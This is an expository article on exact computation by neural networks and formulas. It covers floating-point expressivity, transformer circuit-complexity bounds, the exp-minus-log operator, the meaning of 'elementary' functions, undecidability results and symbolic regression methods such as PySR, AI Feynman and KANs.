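The 2025 theorem assumes that the computer adds numbers from left to right and rounds every activation correctly. Real hardware often does neither. The order of addition can change the result. For example, in the 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Software that computes activations such as the GELU can also be off by several times the gap between neighboring floats.

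Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) dropped both assumptions in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*. They allow any fixed rule for the order of addition. They also allow errors of up to ten gaps in the activation if the format has at least seven digits after the leading 1. For the GELU on the interval from 0 to 8, they measured errors of at most two gaps in 16-bit arithmetic and nine in 32-bit.

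The analysis starts from the requirement that, for any two different inputs, at least one possible first-layer neuron gives different outputs. Otherwise, later layers cannot separate the two inputs.

The cosine fails this test. It is so flat near 0 that in the 16-bit format its rounded value is exactly 1 for every input between −0.02 and 0.02. To separate 0 from the smallest positive float, a neuron needs a bias that moves its input away from the flat part, and a weight of at least 8 to keep the difference from being rounded away. But at x = 8,192, a weight of 8 gives 65,536, which overflows to infinity, and the cosine of infinity is NaN. Cosine networks therefore can't represent every function on the floats from −8,192 to 8,192, but sine networks can, because the sine is steep at 0. Over the real numbers, the two activations are interchangeable, since a bias of π/2 turns one into the other.

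Under mild further conditions, telling the inputs apart is also enough. Park and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers for any target f, using one block of neurons for each input y:

1. The first layer contains neurons that together separate y from every other input.
2. The second layer checks whether each of these neurons' outputs is at least, and at most, its value at y.
3. The third layer outputs a nonzero value only if all the checks succeed, which happens only when the input is y.
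4. The output layer turns this value into f(y) and adds up the blocks.

Padding the sums with enough zeros handles an arbitrary order of addition, because the prescribed order then contains a left-to-right sum of the required length. The theorem covers the sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, GELU, SiLU, sine and identity. For the correctly rounded ReLU in the 16-bit format, it applies to all inputs below 16,384 in absolute value. Three hidden layers can therefore compute the maximum of any number of such floats, whereas computing exact maxima over the real numbers takes more layers as the number of inputs grows, if the weights are binary fractions.

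### A table of answers

The construction stores one answer in a separate block for every possible input, so it is a lookup table. If the input is one 16-bit number between −1 and 1, the table has 30,721 entries. It has about 944 million entries for two such numbers and more than 10⁴⁴ for ten. For a single 32-bit number in the same range, it has about 2.1 billion.

As with the fixed-size lookup formulas, storing x² this way is no simpler than storing random numbers. So a network can equal the rounded square at every float without containing the formula x² in any useful sense.

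One neuron with a correctly rounded squaring activation also gives the rounded square at every float, and it computes the square instead of storing a table of answers. The theorem guarantees only that some network exists, and for most target functions a small one is impossible. The reason is the same counting argument that limits universal formulas, since an architecture needs a different setting of its weights for each function it can represent. With 16-bit weights, an architecture that can assign any of the 63,487 finite floats to each of the 30,721 inputs needs at least about 30,600 weights, nearly one per table entry.

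Changing the number format can reveal that a network depends on rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the step network above, which adds and subtracts 1024, outputs about 0.30005 at x = 0.3 and 0.69995 at x = 0.7. The step disappears because 32-bit floats near 1024 are only about 0.0001 apart. The squaring neuron still computes the square, more accurately than before.

### Reading digits with a transformer

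Language models usually receive numbers as text, so 48,567 may arrive as five separate digits. Most of these models are transformers, networks that take a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and keep a list of numbers for each position. Each layer first computes weighted averages of the lists at other positions for each position, a step called attention, and then applies a small feedforward network to each list separately.

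The same transformer can process sequences of many lengths, so theorists ask what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute for inputs of every length n. They usually let the precision of its internal numbers grow with n, on the order of log n bits, which is enough to number the n positions.

The upper bound on what such a transformer can do comes from threshold circuits. A threshold gate is a neuron with a step activation, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its input bits reaches a given threshold. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that can be solved with one threshold circuit for each input length n, where the depth is constant and the number of gates grows at most polynomially in n. If the answer is a number, each of its bits counts as a separate yes-or-no problem.

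William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers of fixed depth with this limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. The main steps of such a proof are:

1. A quantity with c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values. A circuit of constant depth can therefore store the result of any multiplication, division or exponential of such quantities in a table of acceptable size. The same applies to the small feedforward networks.
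2. Attention adds up contributions from as many as n positions. Threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth because they can count.
3. Each layer of the transformer thus becomes a circuit of constant depth. A fixed number of layers gives a constant total.

Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma showed in 2024 that fixed-depth transformers with a constant number of bits of precision are limited to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits can't decide whether most of their input bits are 1.

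ReLU networks have a similar connection to TC⁰. For whole numbers t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 if t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate exactly. A proof that constant-depth, polynomial-size ReLU networks can't compute some explicit yes-or-no function of n bits would show that the function lies outside TC⁰. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) therefore treats such proofs as at least as hard as a long-standing open problem. Over the real numbers, a short argument about bends shows that one hidden layer can't compute max(0, x, y). That argument doesn't apply to bits, because a function on isolated points has no bends.

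### Long arithmetic in constant depth

A network can add two numbers in constant depth, even though a carry can travel through the whole number, because it can compute all the carries in parallel. In decimal, a column receives a carry exactly when the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and the digits in every column in between add up to 9. The network can check this condition for all pairs of columns at once. In 48,567 + 31,438, the units add up to 15 and the next three columns add up to 9 each, so the leftmost column receives a carry and the sum is 80,005.

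Long multiplication produces one shifted copy of the first number for each digit of the second, and adding these copies is again a sum of many numbers. Division can use a power series. For example, 0.8 is 1 − 0.2, so 1/0.8 is the sum 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …, which approaches 1.25. The terms are products of many equal factors. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) lists all the necessary operations as typical members of TC⁰: sums and products of arbitrarily many integers, and the whole-number quotient of two integers.

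These operations are in TC⁰, so the upper bound doesn't exclude them, but that alone doesn't show that transformers can compute them. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved a matching lower bound for transformers with an idealized form of attention. These transformers can solve every problem in a uniform version of TC⁰, where a simple rule describes all the circuits, if the input includes enough blank tokens for working space. Some choice of weights can therefore perform addition, multiplication and division, though trained models may add in quite different ways.

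### One formula or any formula

A fixed formula such as x²y + 3x consists of a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Each takes constant depth, so the whole formula does too, however many digits x and y have. Constant depth is also enough to compute sin x to any requested number of digits, although no finite sigmoid or ReLU network equals sin x over the real numbers. For x between −1 and 1, n terms of its power series give at least n correct binary digits, and a threshold circuit can compute all the terms in parallel.

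When the formula is itself part of the input, a longer input can contain more deeply nested brackets. Evaluating 3 + 2 × (4 + 5 × (1 + 1)) seems to require working from the inside out, one operation at a time.

A faster method replaces the innermost bracket with an unknown z. The rest of the formula is then 3 + 2 × (4 + 5z) = 11 + 10z, and one part of a circuit can work this out while another computes z = 2. Substituting z gives 31. If the formula is cut in suitable places, each round leaves pieces that are at most a fixed fraction of the previous size, so the number of rounds grows like log n. Theorists often do the arithmetic modulo a fixed prime, keeping only remainders, so that the intermediate numbers stay short.

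NC¹ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of order log n when each gate has at most two inputs. It contains TC⁰. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating a true-or-false formula given as input is NC¹-complete, meaning that the problem is in NC¹ and a simple translation turns every other problem in NC¹ into it. Therefore, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can evaluate every such formula. The same holds for arithmetic formulas modulo a prime.

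A fixed-depth transformer might therefore be able to compute any single textbook formula, if it has enough layers for that formula, but be unable to evaluate every formula given to it as input.

### Are the two classes different?

The separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ still appears to be open as of December 2026. In July, *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) described it as a widely believed conjecture. In June, the work on ReLU networks with binary inputs noted that strong lower bounds are unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three.

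The major results in complexity theory since then concern other questions. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports a new lower bound for circuits that decide whether all items in a list are different. The bound grows slightly faster than the length of the list, but it can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because constant-depth circuits can solve this problem by comparing all pairs of items at once.

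Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that even a modest lower bound for formula evaluation would separate the classes. The classes differ if, for some fixed ε > 0, formula evaluation needs threshold circuits of size at least n^(1+ε) at every constant depth. If the classes were equal, one could cut a long formula into short blocks, evaluate the blocks with small circuits and repeat, which would bring the size below any such bound.

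In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow describes the general difficulty in terms of neural networks. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of weights fails on some hard problem. Similarly, finding one threshold circuit for formula evaluation would settle the smaller question in one direction, but settling it in the other requires proving that no such circuit exists.

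Wide belief in a conjecture is also weaker support for it than it was a year ago. Many hardness results relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that this hypothesis is false, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts on the same blog. Statements about what fixed-depth transformers can't do should therefore keep the condition "if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ".

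### Writing down the steps

A transformer can escape the bound by writing intermediate results before it answers. It outputs one token at a time and adds each token to its own input, so every new token allows another pass through the same layers. For the formula above, it could write

The expression 3 + 2 × (4 + 5 × 2) simplifies to 3 + 2 × (4 + 10), then 3 + 2 × 14, then 3 + 28, then 31.

Each line requires only one operation and some copying, whatever the depth of nesting.

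Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer with five layers can evaluate arithmetic formulas modulo a prime by writing out the steps, and that its width doesn't need to grow with the formula's length. Without the written steps, no fixed number of layers is enough for all lengths, even if the width grows polynomially with the formula's length, provided that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If each line copies what remains of the formula, the length of the written solution grows roughly as the square of the formula's length.

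How much the steps help depends on their number. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that on the order of log n steps add little, since the transformer can still solve only problems that can be solved with a logarithmic amount of memory. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Extra layers are an alternative to written steps. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a depth of order log n is enough to recognize every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can identify. Some regular languages are NC¹-complete. log₂ n is only about 10 for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. The table summarizes these results for inputs of length n. TC¹ is defined like TC⁰ but allows a depth of order log n, so it contains NC¹ and therefore formula evaluation.

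| Transformer | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| Fixed depth, immediate answer | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Fixed depth, polynomially many blank tokens | exactly uniform TC⁰ |
| Order log n repetitions of its layers, polynomially many blank tokens | exactly uniform TC¹ |
| Fixed depth, order log n written steps | only problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Fixed depth, polynomially many written steps | exactly P |

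All these theorems describe growth as inputs get longer, and how well they fit existing models is debatable. In a discussion on Computational Complexity (2025), one reader observed that the number of layers has risen roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Someone replied that they saw a recent trend toward shallower and wider networks, though "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers. A model with a hundred layers may handle every formula that people type. Its maximum input length also makes its set of possible inputs finite, so in principle a lookup table could again give every answer. But even with only ten possible symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, far too many for anyone to build such a table.

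## What counts as an exact formula, and which functions have one?

Whether a function has an exact formula depends on which operations and constants the formula may use. For example, |x| has no formula if only addition, subtraction and multiplication are allowed, but it equals √(x²) if square roots are allowed too. Any function has a one-symbol formula if we add the function itself to the allowed operations.

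The usual name for the functions on the standard list and everything built from them is "elementary functions", but this term has two meanings.

### Two meanings of "elementary"

In the everyday sense, an elementary function is one that a scientific calculator can compute in a finite number of keystrokes. *All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) makes this precise with a list of 36 symbols. Eight are constants and variables, such as π, i and x, 20 are functions of one variable, such as exp, ln, √, sin and arctan, and eight are operations on two numbers, including arithmetic and powers.

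The wider sense goes back to Joseph Liouville in the nineteenth century and Joseph Ritt in the twentieth, who studied which integrals have formulas. Conrad, in *Impossibility theorems for elementary integration*, defines it by a construction. Start with all fractions of polynomials in x with complex coefficients, then add functions one at a time. Each new function must be one of the following:

- the exponential of a function that is already available
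- a logarithm of such a function
- a solution of a polynomial equation whose coefficients are such functions.

Sums, products and quotients of available functions are also available. A function is elementary if it can be built in finitely many steps. The sine is elementary because sin x = (e^(ix) − e^(−ix))/(2i).

This class includes solutions of polynomial equations, some of which no calculator formula can express. One example is the solution f(z) near 0 of f⁵ − f + z = 0, for which f(0.5) ≈ 0.5506. The wider sense of "elementary" includes such functions because the standard method for integrating a fraction of polynomials uses the roots of the denominator, and from degree five on, these roots usually have no formula in radicals.

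The two senses also differ in which constants they allow. The wider one allows every complex number. There are only countably many calculator formulas but uncountably many real numbers c, so most of the functions cx have no calculator formula. Anyone looking for a formula in data therefore needs to specify which constants are allowed as well as which operations.

### An integral outside both classes

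The antiderivative of e^(−x²) is not elementary in either sense. Conrad proves this with a criterion that follows from a theorem of Liouville. Let f and g be fractions of polynomials, with f not zero and g not constant. Then f·e^g has an elementary antiderivative if and only if some fraction of polynomials R satisfies

R′ + g′R = f.

In that case, R·e^g is an antiderivative. For x·e^(−x²), the equation is R′ − 2xR = x. The constant R = −½ solves it, which gives the familiar antiderivative −½e^(−x²). For e^(−x²), the equation is R′ − 2xR = 1, and it has no solution:

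1. If R is a nonzero polynomial of degree n, then 2xR has degree n + 1 and R′ has a lower degree. The left side therefore has degree n + 1 and can't equal 1.
2. If R is not a polynomial, its denominator is zero at some complex number z₀, and near z₀ it grows like 1/(x − z₀)^m for some m ≥ 1. Its derivative grows faster, like 1/(x − z₀)^(m+1), so the term 2xR can't cancel it. The left side is therefore unbounded near z₀, while the right side is 1.

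Statisticians use this integral so often that it has its own name, the error function erf. The area under e^(−t²) from 0 to x is (√π/2)·erf(x), which is an exact formula if erf is on the list of allowed functions. Allowing the GELU activation instead would also work, because its definition contains the same integral.

### One operator and the number 1

Odrzywołek removed symbols from the list of 36 one at a time and checked whether a computer search could rebuild them from the others. Exponentials, logarithms and subtraction turned out to be enough. A further search found a single operation that combines all three,

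eml(x, y) = e^x − ln y,

whose name stands for "exp minus log". Together with the constant 1, it generates the whole list. The grammar fits on one line:

S → 1 | x | eml(S, S).

In other words, an expression is the number 1, a variable, or eml applied to two expressions. The exponential takes one step, because ln 1 = 0 and so eml(x, 1) = e^x. The logarithm takes three:

1. eml(1, x) = e − ln x
2. eml(e − ln x, 1) = e^(e − ln x) = e^e/x
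3. eml(1, e^e/x) = e − (e − ln x) = ln x.

So ln x = eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). Subtraction is then eml(ln x, e^y) = x − y. Addition and multiplication follow from subtraction, and Carney (2026), in *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log*, writes them out in full. They amount to

x + y = e − ((e − x) − y)

and

xy = exp(e − ((e − ln x) − ln y)).

The length of an expression is the number of 1s, variables and emls in it. For example, e^x has length 3 and ln x has length 7. Odrzywołek's compiler translates ordinary formulas into eml without trying to shorten them. The table compares its output with the shortest expressions he found by exhaustive search. The last column counts calculator symbols in the same way.

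| Target | Shortest in eml | Compiler output | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^x | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| ln x | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| x − y | 11 | 83 | 3 |
| xy | 17 | 41 | 3 |
| x + y | 19 | 27 | 3 |
| (x + y)/2 | more than 27 | 287 | 3 |
| π | more than 53 | 193 | 1 |

Multiplication has a shorter expression in eml than addition does, because eml already takes the logarithm of its second input. The search for an expression for π stopped at length 53 without finding one. Even with 1 as the only constant and no variables, there are about 18 trillion expressions of that length.

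### Complex numbers and the logarithm of zero

These formulas take real inputs and give real outputs, but the values in between can be complex. To add 5 and 1, the formula above takes the logarithm of e − 5 ≈ −2.28, which is about 0.82 + πi. The next exponential turns it back into −2.28, and the final result is 6.

A formula for sin x needs complex values, because Hardy's theorem excludes sin x from real expressions of this kind. π comes from ln(−1) = πi. The wider class would also shrink if it were restricted to real values. Conrad notes that arctan x is a logarithm over the complex numbers, but that real exponentials, real logarithms and roots can't produce it.

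A complex number has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi. Odrzywołek uses the principal one, whose imaginary part is greater than −π and at most π. With this choice, the three-step formula for ln x gives −πi instead of πi at x = −1:

1. eml(1, −1) = e − πi
2. eml(e − πi, 1) = −e^e
3. eml(1, −e^e) = e − (e + πi) = −πi.

A formula for i that relies on this step gives −i, so the compiler corrects the sign by hand.

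Some expressions also use ln 0, such as the negation −z = ln 1 − z, which The Endeavour's *Mathematical minimalism* (2026) reproduces from the supplement to the eml paper. Since ln 1 = 0, writing the subtraction in eml gives eml(ln 0, e^z). This works with the conventions ln 0 = −∞ and e^(−∞) = 0, which standard floating-point arithmetic follows. Carney's version, −z = (e − z) − e, avoids ln 0 except at z = e. Avoiding ln 0 can make expressions longer. For example, the shortest expression for ½ grows from 29 symbols to 35.

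Not all software follows these conventions. Python's standard logarithm raises an error at 0, while the proof checker Lean defines ln 0 as 0. Since ln 1 is also 0, the product formula in Lean would give 0 · 5 = 1 · 5 = 5. According to Odrzywołek, later Lean proofs by Naskrecki avoid ln 0 and support the reconstruction. However, some of the trigonometric statements use different expressions for different inputs, or take the real or imaginary part of a result, so they don't quite prove that a single eml expression equals the function everywhere.

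### The quintic and the title

In an April blog post, *Not all elementary functions can be expressed with exp-minus-log*, Robert Smith (2026) accepted the theorem under Odrzywołek's definition but objected to the word "elementary" in Odrzywołek's title. In the wider sense of the word, the roots of the general fifth-degree equation are elementary functions of its coefficients, and Smith showed that no eml expression equals them.

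The proof tracks how a function's values change as its variables move around a closed loop in the complex numbers. For example, when z goes once around 0, √z becomes −√z. For the general quintic, such loops can permute the five roots in all 120 possible ways. The proof then combines two loops a and b by going around a, then b, then backward around a, then backward around b.

1. A loop changes ln z by a multiple of 2πi. The order of such changes doesn't matter, so every combined loop brings ln z back to its starting value.
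2. In an eml expression, logarithms can be inside other logarithms. Combining combined loops in the same way removes one more level of logarithms each time, while exponentials and subtractions add no new levels. After enough rounds, every such loop brings the expression back to its starting value.
3. For the five roots, the first round of combinations gives the 60 even permutations. Combining these gives the same 60 again, so in every round some loop still moves the roots.

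If an eml expression equaled a root, both would have to behave in the same way along every loop, so this is impossible.

In September, Odrzywołek replied that the paper lists exactly which functions it counts as elementary and that critics had applied a different, wider definition. Under that definition, the title would imply an explicit formula for the degree-seven equation in Hilbert's thirteenth problem, which the paper doesn't claim. He argued that a fully accurate title would be "ridiculously long", and that to most people with a scientific or technical education, elementary functions are what a calculator computes.

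The theorem and the objection are both correct, and the dispute is only about the meaning of "elementary". The narrower meaning has a precedent in *What is a closed-form number?* (Chow, 1999), which also left out general polynomial roots because "closed form" suggests an explicit expression and most of these roots have none. Still, claiming "all elementary functions" in a title without qualification is wrong under the standard definition in the theory of integration.

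Chow defines the EL numbers as the smallest set of complex numbers closed under arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. Carney proves that these are exactly the constants that eml can produce from 1. Each is computable, meaning that a program can calculate it to any accuracy. Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, is not computable, so it has no eml expression.

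Particular equations can have closed-form solutions even when there is no general formula. For example, one root of x⁵ − 2 = 0 is the fifth root of 2. But Chow proved that if Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials is true, no root of 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 = 0 is an EL number.

### When are two formulas equal?

We can decide whether two polynomials are equal by multiplying them out and comparing coefficients. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide equality in every case for richer formulas. When the formulas have several variables, a short proof uses the 1970 solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial P with integer coefficients, whether P = 0 has a solution in whole numbers.

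1. Let F = P² + K²·(sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πx_k)), where K is a positive polynomial. The sines are all zero exactly when every x_j is a whole number, so F = 0 exactly at the whole-number solutions of P = 0.
2. If there are no such solutions, |P| is at least 1 at every whole-number point and at least ½ close to it. Farther away, a suitable K makes the sine terms large. F is then at least ¼ everywhere.
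3. Let u = 8F − 1. Without a whole-number solution, u is at least 1 everywhere. With one, u is −1 somewhere.
4. The formula |u| − u equals 0 wherever u ≥ 0 and is positive wherever u < 0. It is therefore equal to 0 everywhere exactly when P = 0 has no whole-number solution.

An algorithm that decided whether formulas of this kind equal 0 would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do. The proof uses only arithmetic, π, the sine and |u| = √(u²), all of which are on a scientific calculator. Richardson's own theorem also uses the exponential function and needs only one variable.

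Whether an algorithm can decide if a function has a root again depends on the list of operations. According to Laczkovich's *Elementary functions*, no algorithm can decide whether a function in a given class has a real root if the class includes all sums and products of 1, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x·sin(xⁿ)). If cos(xⁿ) replaces sin(x·sin(xⁿ)) in that list, an algorithm can decide whether there is a root in a given interval, provided Schanuel's conjecture is true.

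Comparing constants is easier than comparing functions. Richardson found a procedure that decides whether an expression for a number equals zero, and it always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Computing decimals alone can't settle such questions. *Calcium* (2020), which describes software for exact arithmetic, gives exp(−e^(−e^N)) as an example of a number that is very hard to tell from 1. For N = 10, it differs from 1 by about 10^(−9566).

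In practice, people test candidate formulas numerically and then try to prove the ones that pass. Odrzywołek replaced x and y with two constants that probably have no formula of this kind, 0.577216… and 1.28243…, and looked for eml expressions with the right value. A true identity must pass this test, but rounding can let a false one pass too. Symbolic software can also make mistakes. Odrzywołek reports that some apparent counterexamples to the eml formulas arose because Mathematica's simplifier had accepted false identities.

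### Short in one language, long in another

Translating a formula from one list of operations to another can change its length considerably. On a calculator, x²y + 3x takes nine symbols if we write x² as x·x. In eml, a sum takes 17 more symbols than its two parts combined, and a product takes 15 more. If we write 3x as x + x + x, the whole formula takes 87 symbols in eml. In the other direction, replacing each eml with an exponential, a logarithm and a subtraction at most doubles the length.

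Sometimes the difference in length is exponential. With a key for squaring, x^1024 takes 11 symbols, one x and ten squarings. With only addition, subtraction and multiplication, a formula's degree can't exceed the number of times x appears, so x^1024 needs at least 1,024 copies of x and 2,047 symbols in total. In eml, 421 symbols are enough, because squaring can use a² = exp(2 ln a), which contains a only once. Naming intermediate results also shortens the calculation. If y₁ = x·x, y₂ = y₁·y₁ and so on, ten multiplications give x^1024.

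A formula can also be short because its operations are complicated. Following a construction by Martin Goldstern, Odrzywołek defines an operation ∗ for which

x + y = ((−1) ∗ x) ∗ y.

The first step turns x into a code between 10 and 11. Because the code is in this range, the second step recovers x from it and adds y. Codes in other ranges stand for subtraction, multiplication and division. The formula for x + y has only five symbols, compared with 19 in eml, but the definition of ∗ has eight separate cases. With another pair of cases, ∗ could also compute the quintic root f(z) or any other function, just as an activation can contain a library of polynomials. A fair comparison of formula lengths therefore has to include the definitions of the operations.

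## How is a formula recovered from data?

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. The user supplies the data and a list of allowed operations, and a program looks for both the shape of the expression and the constants in it. Training a neural network, by contrast, only adjusts the constants in an expression of fixed shape. Current programs are good at finding short formulas in clean data. With longer formulas or noisy data, they often return an expression that fits almost perfectly but isn't the one that generated the data.

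### Kepler's law from six planets

In 1619, Johannes Kepler published a law that relates a planet's distance from the Sun, a, to the time T that it takes to complete an orbit. If we measure a in units of the Earth's distance and T in years, the law is T = a·√a. Kepler had the following data:

| Planet | a | T |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.389 | 0.240 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.615 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 |
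| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.862 |
| Saturn | 9.51 | 29.457 |

Most programs store a formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and every other node is an operation on the branches below it. The tree for a·√a has four nodes: the multiplication, a, the square root and another a. Suppose a program may use +, −, ×, ÷, √, the variable a, and constants whose values it fits afterward. Then only 72 trees have four nodes or fewer, so the program can try them all.

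One of them is c·a. The ratio a/T falls from 1.62 for Mercury to 0.32 for Saturn, so no value of c suits both planets. The best compromise is c = 1.03, which makes the prediction for Mercury 67% too high and the one for Saturn 67% too low. Replacing the constant with √a gives a·√a, which is within 1.0% for all six planets and has no constant to fit. (Most programs minimize the squared error instead of the largest relative error, but the procedure is the same.)

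The table compares several candidates. Neptune, which Kepler didn't know about, shows how well they work outside the data.

| Formula for T | Nodes | Largest error, six planets | Error for Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 68% | 82% |
| 1.03·a | 3 | 67% | 81% |
| a·√a | 4 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 0.541·a·a | 5 | 66% | 197% |
| 0.997·a·√a | 6 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| ReLU network with five neurons | 46 | 0 | 31% |

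Longer formulas can usually fit better, so many programs keep the most accurate formula of each length and then choose a compromise. The formulas on this list that improve on every shorter one form the Pareto front. Here the error drops from 67% to 1.0% at four nodes, and two more nodes reduce it only to 0.7%, which suggests choosing the four-node formula, a·√a. Tolerating too much error leads to formulas that are too simple. In *Globally Optimal Symbolic Regression* (2017), a solver given data on planets around other stars found a version of Kepler's law when the allowed error was small, but found simpler, wrong formulas when it was larger.

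The network in the last row joins the six points with straight segments. It fits the data exactly, but nobody could read Kepler's law off its 16 weights and biases. Beyond Saturn it continues along its last segment, so it predicts a period of 113 years for Neptune instead of 165. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a cooling object. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes predicts temperatures below room temperature at later times, whereas the predictions of a formula from symbolic regression remain sensible.

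Being a short formula is no guarantee of this, though. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 symbolic regression methods on 12 small scientific data sets, one of which has six planets and Kepler's law as its accepted model. Of the best formulas for the planets, the one closest to Kepler's law in length and accuracy was

1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

which fits almost perfectly. But tanh levels off, so this formula sets an upper limit on how long an orbit can take, and Kepler's law has no such limit. The preparation of the data may have contributed. Aldeia and colleagues first standardized every variable, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the new units, Kepler's law becomes (pa + q)^1.5 − r with three awkward constants. That takes nine nodes even if powers are allowed, almost as many as the ten of the tanh formula.

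### Evolving a population of formulas

Genetic programming is the most common search method. It keeps a population of formulas, changes them at random and favors the ones that fit well. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes the widely used program PySR, which works as follows with its default settings:

1. Create 40 separate populations of 1,000 small random expressions.
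2. Draw 12 expressions from a population and rank them by error, with a penalty for lengths that are already common. Select the best one with probability 0.9, otherwise the second best with the same probability, and so on.
3. Copy the selected expression and change it at random, for example by altering a constant, replacing an operation, or inserting or deleting a branch. In 1% of cases, select two expressions instead and let them exchange branches.
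4. Put the result in place of the oldest expression in the population. If a change makes the fit worse, reject it with a probability that rises as the round goes on.
5. After 300,000 such steps, simplify all the expressions and fit their constants with a standard optimizer.
6. Copy some good expressions from one population to another and start the next round. At the end, return the best expression of each length.

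Replacing the oldest expression instead of the worst keeps a population from settling on one form too early. PySR also simplifies expressions only occasionally, because a useless expression can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x is always 0, but changing one x to y turns it into x·x − x·y.

A search can discard the right tree if its constants are poorly fitted, because a wrong tree with well-chosen constants can have a smaller error. *Kozax* (2025) compares three genetic programs on Kepler's law and two others. DEAP had the largest errors on all three laws, possibly because it doesn't optimize constants.

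Even with good constants, a formula's error can be a poor guide to how close the search is to the right structure. Cranmer points out that x/y and x·y are a single change apart as trees but give completely different values. A formula with nearly the right structure may therefore fit badly.

### Simplifying the problem first

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced in 2020, looks for structure that can break a large problem into smaller ones. Suppose the unknown law is F = m₁m₂/(x₁ − x₂)², the gravitational attraction between two masses on a line, in suitable units. The method goes roughly like this:

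1. Use the physical units of the variables to combine them into a smaller number of quantities without units, where possible.
2. Try low-degree polynomials, then all short formulas in order of length.
3. If nothing fits, train an ordinary neural network on the data. The network approximates the unknown function at points where there are no measurements.
4. Add the same amount to x₁ and x₂. If the network's output hardly changes, only their difference matters, so replace both with z = x₁ − x₂.
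5. Check whether f(m, z)·f(m′, z′) is close to f(m, z′)·f(m′, z) for many choices of the masses m and m′ and the distances z and z′. If so, f is a function of the masses times a function of z.
6. Start again with each of the smaller problems, here m₁m₂ and 1/z².

The network in step 3 only has to approximate the law, which universal approximation allows, and the formula can still be exact. The method works only if the law has such structure and the network is accurate enough to reveal it.

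According to *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), the program AI Feynman could rediscover one hundred equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. The paper uses the program to recover the orbit of Mars from 180 positions in tables that Kepler compiled. Some of its experiments made the task easier by transforming angles in advance or restricting the search to formulas for orbits.

### Networks with readable parts

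Another approach is to train a network whose weights a person can read as a formula. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius's Equation Learner (EQL) uses operations such as sine, cosine and multiplication as activations. Training minimizes the error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. After removing the small weights, one can write the remaining network as a formula. For example, if one sine neuron of weight 1 remains, the formula is sin x. Trees of Odrzywołek's operator eml, with adjustable inputs, are networks of the same general kind.

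Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that such a network can recover only formulas that fit its architecture. For instance, a two-layer network of sines and products can't equal ln x, however well it approximates ln x on an interval.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) don't need a list of operations until after training. Every connection has its own adjustable curve, usually a spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. The neurons only add. Turning a trained KAN into a formula takes these steps:

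1. Train it with a penalty that favors few active connections, and remove the rest.
2. Compare each remaining curve with a library of named functions such as x², sin x and e^x. For each function g, fit constants so that c·g(px + q) + d comes as close to the curve as possible.
3. Replace ("snap") the curve with the function that fits best, or with one that the user chooses.
4. Train the remaining constants again.

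For the target xy, a KAN may learn two sums, x + y and x − y, followed by two curves close to ¼t² and −¼t². Snapping the curves to exactly those functions gives ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which equals xy on the whole plane. Snapping can also choose the wrong function. Between −½ and ½, sin t and t − t³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so a slightly inaccurate curve could match either. The choice makes little difference on that interval, but at t = 10, sin t is about −0.5 and t − t³/6 is about −157.

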